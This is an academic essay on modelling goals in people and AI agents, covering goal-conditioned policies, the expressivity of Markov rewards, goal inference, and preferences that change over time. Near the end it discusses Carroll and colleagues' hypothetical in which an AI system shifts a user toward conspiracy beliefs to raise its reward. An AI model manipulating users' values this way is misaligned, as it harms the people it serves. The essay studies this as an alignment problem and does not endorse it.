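The simpler rival explanation is that people have goals, say what they are, and copy methods that seem likely to work. To decide between this and mindshaping, researchers would have to separate having a goal from stating it.

Researchers could record people's choices in private, then ask some of them at random to state a goal to someone who will check on them. If the statement only reports a goal that people already have, the earlier choices should predict later behaviour equally well in both groups. If the statement helps to create the goal, people who made one should act more in line with it than their earlier choices suggested. Some would probably do so just to avoid embarrassment, so after a few weeks the researchers could tell everyone who had stated a goal that the checks had ended. Anyone who then gave up would have been pursuing a different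 goal, such as avoiding embarrassment. Those who carried on might have made the stated goal their own, as McGeer would expect.

This experiment wouldn't show whether people had copied a pattern. To test that, researchers could look for school leavers who say they want to become nurses and who learn that hospitals now train nurses themselves and no longer accept degrees. If that goal guides a school leaver's choice, she should apply to a hospital even if none of her friends have. If she is copying her friends, she should still apply to university as long as they do, and she might sincerely explain that she is doing it to become a nurse.

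## How can a model treat the goal as a variable?

A school leaver who says she wants to be a nurse may decide a year later to become a chef instead. Standard models can't represent this change because they give each agent one fixed reward function. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) say that human goals combine, depend on the situation and change over time. To model an agent like this, we have to let the goal vary while the rest of the agent stays the same.

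### Giving the agent its goal as an input

Reinforcement learning researchers treat the goal as a variable by using a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), in which the probability of each action a depends on both the situation s and the goal g.

Suppose the kitchen has a tin for coffee and a caddy for tea, and a café further away always has both. An agent rewarded only for coffee will learn to go to the kitchen if the tin is full and to the café otherwise. If someone tells it "tea instead", it will keep doing this until its designer changes the reward and trains it again. A goal-conditioned agent can switch to tea immediately.

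| Coffee tin | Tea caddy | Told "coffee" | Told "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Full | Empty | Kitchen | Café |
| Empty | Full | Café | Kitchen |
| Empty | Empty | Café | Café |

To do this, the agent must already know what "tea" refers to, where to find some and how to tell when it has succeeded. It might have practised getting tea, or it might work out where to go from general knowledge about kitchens and cafés. An agent that had memorised the eight answers would behave the same way until someone asked for something else, such as cocoa. So a goal-conditioned policy may store only a ready-made means for each goal. We would have better evidence that an agent separates goals from means if it could use what it had learned for other goals to pursue one it had never practised.

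### Combining two goals

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow the distinction between an expression's form and its meaning from linguistics. They treat goals as expressions that can be combined, and the meaning of a goal as a preference over policies. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing because they favour roughly the same behaviour. But "cook at home more" may be easier to plan with, since a person can start from one dish instead of thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

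They use an example about a rat to show that combining goals is different from combining behaviours. We can put it on a grid. The rat starts at (0, 0), with a big yellow cheese at (4, 0), a small blue one at (2, 2) and a small pink one at (2, −2). If it wants to collect the blue cheese on its way to the yellow one, its best route goes through (2, 2). If it wants to collect the pink one on the way, its best route goes through (2, −2). Now suppose it wants to collect both on the way. If we average the two routes, the rat's position halfway is

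½ × (2, 2) + ½ × (2, −2) = (2, 0),

so it walks straight to the yellow cheese and misses both small ones. If it tosses a coin to choose between the routes, it gets only one of the small ones. The best route for the combined goal visits both small cheeses, in either order, before the yellow one. It is about 9.7 units long, compared with 5.7 for either of the original routes.

The rat therefore has to combine its goals before it plans a route. It couldn't do this if it had stored only the two routes, because a route doesn't record which of its points mattered. This is a good reason to store goals separately from means. With ten simple goals, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets of goals an agent might want to achieve together. An agent that stores goals separately needs only the ten goals and a way of planning, while one that stores finished policies needs 1,023 policies. Storing goals separately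 also makes new knowledge easier to use. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps can add stretching to her training, whatever race she is preparing for.

This argument shows why the separation would be useful, but not that people's minds work this way. Planning also takes time, so storing the policy may be more efficient for a pair of goals that often occur together. But the argument is a problem for designs like Prudkov's network, which spreads goal and means over the same connections and so has no separate goal to combine with another.

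Adding a goal can also change behaviour in ways the agent didn't intend. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours, and sets herself the subgoal of beating the previous day's time. If she rewards herself for every improvement but doesn't mind getting slower, she does best by getting slower and improving again, over and over. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. The extra reward for moving from situation s to s′ should be

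γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is a score for each situation and γ is the discount. If Φ is her speed and γ is 1, she gains a point for each extra kilometre per hour and loses one for each kilometre per hour she drops, so going round in circles earns her nothing.

### What a reward function can express

Many reinforcement learning researchers accept Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of some reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, and proves that some environments have tasks that no such reward can express.

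For example, suppose a woman has a coffee break in the morning and another in the afternoon, and likes variety. She is happy with any policy that takes her to the kitchen once and the café once. Let the reward be *a* for the kitchen and *b* for the café in the morning, and *c* for the kitchen and *d* for the café in the afternoon.

| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
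| Kitchen | Café | Yes | a + γd |
| Café | Kitchen | Yes | b + γc |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | No | a + γc |
| Café | Café | No | b + γd |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others, whatever numbers we choose. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an agent with two actions must use a different one in each of two situations.

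According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), in general a set of policies can be the best policies for some Markov reward only if we can describe the set by listing the permitted actions for each situation separately. For the woman's breaks, the list would have to permit both places both times, and so would also permit two trips to the kitchen. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

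A single policy is easier to express. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) suggests giving the agent +1 each time it follows the policy and −1 each time it doesn't. But like the utility function that rewards a woman for doing exactly what she did last week, this reward gives no information about what the policy is for.

Abel and colleagues randomly generated tasks for small environments, most with four situations and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly all of their tests, some tasks could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share of such tasks tended to grow as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward function expressing it in all of them. A reward that expresses a goal in one environment may therefore fail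 to express it in another. Not every environment has an inexpressible task, and the original theorem doesn't claim this, although Abel and Ho's informal summary makes it sound as if they all do. If there is only one situation, for example, a reward can pick out any set of actions.

We can solve the woman's problem by making the reward depend on where she went earlier. If the description of the afternoon includes where she went in the morning, she can get a reward of 1 for going to the other place. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that reward machines, which keep a simple record of what has happened, can express a ranking like hers. We can also solve the problem by using more than one number for the reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that rewards with several dimensions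 can pick out every set of policies of this kind, apart from degenerate cases. One number could count the woman's trips to the kitchen and another her trips to the café, and she would want at least 1 of each.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a single Markov reward is enough to express a goal. They define a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of experiences. The environment isn't part of the preference. It determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to work out how to bring about a good one. They don't define a goal as a set of policies, because that would leave the agent little to do except carry one of them out. Defining goals over histories separates goals from means more clearly than Abel and Ho's definition does.

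A Markov reward can express such a preference if and only if it meets five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, applied to gambles over histories. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same experience t comes before two possible futures, A and B. It may shrink the preference between them, but it must not reverse it:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

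where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The woman violates this condition. After a morning in the kitchen she prefers the café, which requires u(café) to be greater than u(kitchen), and after a morning in the café she prefers the kitchen, which requires the opposite. Nobody would call her irrational for liking variety. The condition limits what the reward can remember, and has little to do with whether her goal is sensible.

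One might object that people often violate even the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are different from her behaviour, so she can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This is plausible for mistakes that people correct when they notice them, but less so for the Allais choices, which many people keep after seeing the conflict. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward can't represent goals that a person is unable to compare, like the musician's two careers. Rewards with several dimensions can leave such options unranked, but Bowling and colleagues point out that using them means giving up at least one of the five conditions.

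### Writing a goal as a program

"One coffee from each place" is awkward to write as a Markov reward but easy to write as a short program that checks a record of the day. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) proposes that programs can represent many of the odd goals people invent. It mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park, an example from Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz. A program for his goal would need to keep a list of the spaces he had used.

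To collect more examples, researchers asked people online to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a one-player game with a scoring system. They kept 98 games and translated each one into a program by hand. People reused a few basic ideas. If we ignore which objects a game mentions, five structures made up almost half of everything in the programs, but half of the 126 structures appeared only once. People also took physics into account. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

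These programs score a record of what the player did but contain no instructions for doing it. A program that awards a point for each ball in the bin doesn't specify how to throw. However, a program can restrict the means. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Carrying the block to the desk would produce the same final state but score nothing. The player's goal includes part of the method, as it does for a child who thinks there is a proper way to open a box.

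The researchers then built a system that invents games. They made damaged copies of the human games by replacing parts of the programs at random, and trained a scoring function to tell the originals from the copies. The system repeatedly altered games and kept the highest-scoring one of each type to produce a variety. Then 100 other people rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. Some of the generated games belonged to a type that a participant had also used, and others to new types. The table gives the average advantage of the human games on a five-point scale.

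| Rating | Compared with generated games of a familiar type | Compared with generated games of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The differences for familiar types could all be due to chance. Games of new types did clearly worse on the first three ratings, perhaps because their parts didn't always fit together. Raters found games that the scoring function scored highly more fun and more human-like, but less creative.

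The study shows that programs can describe many invented goals, but it doesn't show that people store their goals as programs. The researchers asked for games with scores, left out unclear ones, and translated the rest into programs themselves. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. The goal of the woman who wanted a quieter life would also be hard to write this way, because she had to look for means before she knew what would count as success.

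Language models can now do some of the work of translating goals into code. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), a language model receives a goal such as "make the red ball collide with the green object" and writes a program that checks whether a physics simulation achieves it, giving partial credit between 0 and 1.

### Imagining goals in words

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent called IMAGINE that makes up its own goals. Unlike Riveland and Pouget's networks, which received rules for responding, this agent works from descriptions of outcomes. It can move around a simple simulated world, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. Plants grow only with water. After each attempt, a simulated partner describes what the agent achieved,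 and the agent adds these descriptions to its list of goals. It trains a network to judge whether a situation matches a description, and a goal-conditioned policy to bring about matching situations.

The agent invents goals by swapping words. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", although its partner never tells it that plants can grow.

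The agent is like the woman who decides to grow her own coffee without knowing how. At first it brought plants food as often as water, as it would for animals. After it adopted the goal of growing plants and practised, it kept that goal but changed the means, bringing water more often because its judging network recognised success only when it brought water.

Agents that imagined goals succeeded at 76% of the tasks their partner had never described, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. Using random strings of words as goals instead brought no clear improvement. Imagining goals helped even though only 45% of the imagined goals were possible. The agent sometimes tried impossible ones, such as feeding the furniture.

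Language alone wasn't enough. When the policy network took in the whole scene at once instead of processing each object separately, agents succeeded at only 15% of the new tasks with imagined goals and 17% without them. The agent also had more help than the woman would. Its partner made sure that each scene contained the objects it needed, and it had already learned to carry supplies to animals. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), which discusses agents that set their own goals, adds that IMAGINE learns only simple sentence patterns. Any code with swappable parts might have worked as well as words. The experiment still shows that an agent can adopt a goal nobody has described to it and then find a means, if it can recognise success.

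Language-model agents also receive their goals as text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, written maps of mazes and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first, which shows that it could handle a subgoal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't fully override this. They also trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one.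 This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a wrong picture of the maze, although some moves would match by chance because there were only four options. The evidence that the model uses this picture is weak, because altering its internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once.

### What chooses among the goals?

An agent that can pursue many goals still needs something to select the next one. A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a user. IMAGINE picks its goals at random and is equally likely to draw from the goals its partner has described as from those it has imagined. In Davidson and colleagues' system, the scoring function picks games that resemble human ones, but no part of the system plays them.

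One could argue that this only moves the fixed goal to a higher level. Dennis imagines an agent that makes paper clips until a higher utility function, which measures the good of humanity, indicates that there are enough, and then starts making something else. She is replying to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, and she expects him to object that the higher function is still a final goal that the agent can't change, in which case paper clips were only ever a subgoal.

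We can make a similar argument about any goal-conditioned agent. Suppose we count the current goal as part of the situation, and set the reward at 1 if the agent achieves that goal and 0 otherwise. The agent then has one permanent reward function, for achieving whatever its current goal is. But an agent that maximised this reward and could choose its own goals would choose the easiest ones. For example, a woman standing in the kitchen would adopt the goal of being in the kitchen. IMAGINE doesn't do this, because its goals are drawn at random and its policy can't influence the draw. People don't always choose the easiest goals either. Some try to park in every space in a car park.

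A fixed rule for selecting goals also isn't necessarily a goal. Following Kenton and colleagues, we can ask whether the selection would change if it had different effects. IMAGINE draws its goals at random, so its selection wouldn't change, and we have no reason to attribute a higher goal to it. But an agent that selected whichever goal it expected to learn most from would switch from stacking blocks to another goal if stacking stopped teaching it anything. Learning would then be its final goal, and stacking blocks a subgoal. Davidson and colleagues list learning progress, curiosity and novelty among the objectives that could guide the choice of goals, but leave them out of their own model.

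Such objectives might also explain why people take up arbitrary goals. Davidson and colleagues credit Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz with the idea that pursuing complex and varied goals makes an agent more adaptable, because the agent learns to represent its surroundings in flexible ways. Someone who parks in every space will know the car park better than someone who always parks by the door. Adaptability could explain why people tend to set themselves such goals even if it isn't what any of them wants. In Ngo's terms, adaptability might be the design objective, while the person's own goal is to fill in the last space. We could test whether adaptability was Wild's final goal by offering him, halfway through, a course that would make him more adaptable than parking in the remaining spaces would. If it was, he should give up the car park and take the course.

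## What can be inferred about an agent whose goals change, and by which goals should it be judged?

Offering Gareth Wild a course in adaptability would reveal his final goal only if he plans sensibly. If he turned it down and kept parking, he might care more about the car park than about adaptability, or he might want to be adaptable but not see that the course would help. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour has this problem, and it gets harder when goals can change, because a person may start acting differently through a new goal, a new belief or a mistake.

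### Three readings of one policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skills, biases and lapses. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They call the proof trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy, but the result means that behaviour alone can't rule out any goal.

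Suppose again that coffee at home is worth 10 to the coffee drinker, café coffee 7 and no coffee 0. She goes to the kitchen when the tin is full and to the café when it is empty. Her behavior fits at least three interpretations.

| Reading | Tin full: kitchen, café | Tin empty: kitchen, café | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with reward R | 10, 7 | 0, 7 | Takes the highest number |
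| Perfectly perverse planner with reward −R | −10, −7 | 0, −7 | Takes the lowest number |
| Fixed rule with no reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows the rule whatever the numbers |

A friend who wants to help her should bring her coffee on the first reading and keep it away from her on the second. On the third, what he does makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever he does, there is some reward function he can't rule out under which his result falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

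Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If her housemate puts tea in the tin, a sensible planner who loves coffee and a perverse one who hates it will both go to the café, and a long enough rule can cover that morning too. MEG, the measure of goal-directedness from behaviour, doesn't distinguish the two planners either, because it allows β to be negative.

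When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The fixed-rule reading comes close to this minimum, because it only adds "whatever the reward" to the policy. A reading on which she perfectly maximises a reward for doing exactly what she does comes equally close. If we found a sensible reading, with her real tastes and lapses, we could reverse it by adding two minus signs, which would hardly lengthen the program.

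A sensible reading is probably longer than these empty ones, because it has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading would have to include the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible reading is longer but don't prove it. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right reading is a single character.

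This is consistent with Orseau and colleagues, who treated "it wants to win at Go" as a short description of a program. The shortest description of a person's policy may well contain something like a goal. But we can relabel the whole description as a fixed rule while adding almost nothing to its length, so its length doesn't tell us which part to call the goal.

To infer more, an observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the perverse planner, but it treats mistakes as random, so someone who put off going to the dentist every month for years would seem to prefer toothache.

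Looking inside the person may help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has a better hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she relied on the cards or on his confidence. But we would first have to know what each part of the procedure stood for, which is hard to work out in a brain.

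### Does a person have one true set of wants?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that even complete physical knowledge would reveal what a person really wants. He starts with a thermostat. We can usefully say that it wants the house to be at the set temperature. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat doesn't try to unblock them, and it acts as if it cared only about the ground floor. We could keep correcting our description to cover this and other cases, but eventually we would be describing voltages, and the word "wants" would add nothing.

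Steiner sees no fact that makes one description of a person's values the true one. He uses himself as an example. Among our distant ancestors, he would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. But he also eats Doritos when offered them, so we might say instead that he wants things that taste good. If someone pumped heroin into him, he would seek more heroin, and a description of his brain chemistry would work better. Each description works over some range of situations. A computer therefore can't learn human values just by assuming that people are agents and working out what they want. It would have to learn which descriptions people themselves find appropriate.

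A commenter replied that anyone who builds an AI already wants something from it, and needs only a notion of wanting good enough for that purpose. Such notions also help us predict outcomes. We can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player without being able to predict his moves, while anyone using a purely mechanical description would have to work out the moves. Steiner agreed that people want things in this everyday sense, and the commenter agreed that nobody can identify a single true want directly from a person's physical state.

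Their remaining disagreement matters little when someone asks for coffee, since every reasonable description of her leads to the same advice. It matters more with the Doritos, because a man who eats them every evening may also say he wishes he didn't like them. Another commenter objected that the thermostat can't think about its own wants in this way. Steiner answered that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function. Both could be right, because what the man says is evidence about his wants even if it doesn't completely rank them.

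### Inferring a goal from actions and words

Speech is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. Someone who hated coffee but always acted against their own goals would ask for coffee. But if we assume that people act fairly sensibly and say things that fit their plans, we can use their words to resolve ambiguities in their actions, and vice versa.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to want coffee, tea or cocoa. The coffee and the cocoa are in tins, the tea is in a caddy, and she makes cocoa with hot milk. She puts the kettle on and says, "Could you pass me the tin?" By Bayes's rule, the probability of each goal, given what she does and says, is proportional to the probability of her action given that goal times the probability of her words given that goal.

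| Goal | Puts the kettle on | Asks for the tin | Product | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Tea | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Cocoa | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Coffee would have a probability of 0.47 based on the kettle alone, the same as tea, and 0.48 based on the words alone, the same as cocoa.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from her actions and words. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan for the person and itself, then calculates how likely her actions would be under that plan. A language model estimates how likely her sentence would be as a summary of part of the plan. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, given how probable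 each goal is.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that she needs three of each. The table gives the average probability the assistant assigned to the true goal.

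| Evidence used | Keys and gems | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

With four gems, an assistant that knew nothing would give each a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone revealed little. The 100 people who tried the gem puzzles averaged 0.67, and CLIPS's judgements about goals had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ratings. The researchers wrote the problems to vary how much the actions and the words revealed, so these figures don't show how much each contributes in ordinary life.

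CLIPS depends on normative assumptions. It considers only positive values of β, which rules out perverse planners, and it assumes that the person's words describe a plan for reaching her goal. It also starts with a complete list of possible goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal and plan becomes impossible when there are too many. CLIPS would never infer a goal like Wild's unless someone had put it on the list.

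### Three ways a goal can change

CLIPS also assumes that a person's goal stays fixed. But a school leaver might start training as a nurse and decide a year later to become a chef. At least three changes could explain this decision.

| What changed | Example | What we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| A subgoal | She wanted a secure job and heard that restaurants were short of staff | She goes back to nursing if she learns that the rumour was false |
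| How specific the goal is | She wanted to look after people and realised that she meant feeding them | She gives up cooking if it turns out not to look after anyone |
| A final goal | She no longer cares about security or looking after people, and loves cooking for itself | Neither discovery changes her mind |

Only the last row clearly requires a new utility function. In the first, her beliefs have changed, so a different action now has the highest expected utility under the same function. The second is harder to classify, because her goal may have been too vague to settle whether cooking counted. She may also be wrong about which change took place. In the choice blindness experiments, people readily explained choices they had never made, so a record of what she said before she changed course would help.

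Appetite is another awkward case. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, think it debatable whether a person's preferences have changed when she doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it. They generally wouldn't count a change of belief as a change of reward. But they point out that current methods for learning rewards from people's judgements don't separate these influences, because a person's answers depend on her beliefs, mood and appetite as well as her lasting values.

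### When earlier and later selves disagree

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning by adding a variable, θ, for the person's current state of mind. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and actions can change θ as well as the outside world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

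The school leaver's choice could be ambiguous in this sense. Suppose she is choosing how to spend three years, and she now values each year of nursing at 6 and each year of cooking at 2. After a year in a restaurant, she would value each year of cooking at 9 and each year of nursing at 1. If she becomes a nurse, her values stay the same.

| Who judges | Three years of nursing | Three years of cooking |
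|---|---|---|
| Her present self | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| The chef she could become | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| In each year, whoever she is that year | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 |

The first two judges rank the careers in opposite orders. The third prefers cooking, but over two years it would prefer nursing, by 12 to 11. We would still have to choose between the judges if we counted her current goal as part of the situation, as we could for a goal-conditioned agent. The obvious way to count it amounts to choosing the third judge.

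The third judge also gives anyone who influences her a reason to make her easier to please. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. After three steps the total is 100, more than the system could have got by leaving him alone.

Always siding with the earlier self doesn't solve the problem. Derek, a character adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep urging him to write poems. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when he started using such an assistant, it would work to keep him one.

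Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which self should judge and find fault with all of them. The most cautious lets the system act only if every self the person could become would like the result at least as much as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob but would often prevent the system from doing anything. They also observe that the numbers in Bob's example would fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. So we can't tell from the numbers which self should judge, much as we couldn't tell from the coffee drinker's behaviour what she wanted.

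We can judge whether the school leaver plans well by comparing each action with the goals and beliefs she had at the time. Working hard at nursing for a year and then leaving doesn't make her a bad planner. It is harder to decide which goals she, or someone advising her, should serve when the choice itself will change her goals.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should treat this as a problem of combining the views of a group. Her overall utility function is a weighted average,

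U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where each U is the utility function of one of her selves, past, present or future, and the weights α add up to 1. For the probabilities of different outcomes, Pettigrew has her use her present beliefs.

Let α be the weight of the school leaver's future self and 1 − α the weight of her present self. If she becomes a nurse, the chef never exists, so nursing is worth 18 to both her present self and the future nurse. Cooking is worth 6(1 − α) + 27α = 6 + 21α, so she should cook if α is above 4/7. If we also count the low value that the chef she might have been would put on nursing, the threshold falls to 1/3. It therefore matters a great deal whether we count the preferences of merely possible selves. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the chef means as much as a 9 from the present self, which needs a separate defence.

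Some of Pettigrew's cases show why neither the present nor the future self should always decide alone. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but probably won't then, and it would be odd to buy the trip because of his tastes today. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, and she can avoid the risk by waiting three months. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she had it, but she would presumably be just as glad of a child conceived later, so her future gladness gives her no reason not to wait. Her present self prefers to wait, and a weighted average that counts only the selves she would actually have also supports waiting.

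Cheragh's case is harder because she will regret either choice. If she writes her novel, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Asking which choice she will be glad of therefore gives her no stable answer. A weighted average can give her one, but only after she has decided how much weight each self gets, and Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to that question.

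The formula also ignores how a change came about. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related worry about "nudges", small changes to how governments present choices to people. On one test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects approve of it by their own standards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that they may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew uses his weighted average to find a better test. Giving the earlier self some weight makes it harder for a nudge to pass just by changing people's values. But if the later self also has some weight, and there is no limit on how strongly it can approve, strong enough approval will still outweigh the earlier self's objection.

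### Values a person doesn't have yet

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that people can't work out the utility of some choices, such as becoming a parent, by imagining the outcome. A person who has never had a child can't know what having her own will be like, and the experience may also change what she values. Paul suggests that she could instead decide by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

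One reply is that she can treat her future utilities as unknown facts and assign probabilities to them. If half of the school leavers like her came to value each year of cooking at 9, and the other half still valued it at 2, she could average the two values. Paul objects that someone who decides based on other people's reactions isn't choosing authentically. I think this works better as a description of what the calculation leaves out than as an objection to it. Other people's experience is good evidence about how satisfied she will be, but she can't learn from it whether she should want to become that kind of person.

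Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives an account of how someone can want to acquire values they don't yet fully have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class in order to come to love classical music. The student doesn't love it yet, so she can't have enrolled out of love for it, and she may not be after a good mark either. On Callard's view, the student acts for a value she only partly grasps, and she expects to understand her reason better once she has learned more. She acquires the value by working at it over months, so no single decision has to change her values. She should be judged by the values of her later self, because that is the person she was trying to become.

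The phrase "love classical music" gives the student a goal before she knows what loving it is like, just as "grow coffee" gives a goal to a woman who has no plants. The student's case is stranger because she doesn't yet fully understand what would count as success.

Callard's account distinguishes two people whom a weighted average might treat alike. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. He expects to change if he spends more time with his friend Gail, who seems to him to strike the right balance. Bob, by contrast, didn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent this difference, because each reward function assigns value to what happens in the world and not to a change from one reward function to another.

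Wanting to change isn't a perfect guide, however. Bob might have studied conspiracy theories for months, believing he was learning to see through lies, and he would have looked a lot like the music student. An adviser could ask whether Bob would still have wanted to change if he had known what he would come to believe and why. But people also change legitimately in ways they would have refused beforehand. Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He may disapprove of that change now, but nobody will have to deceive him for it to happen.
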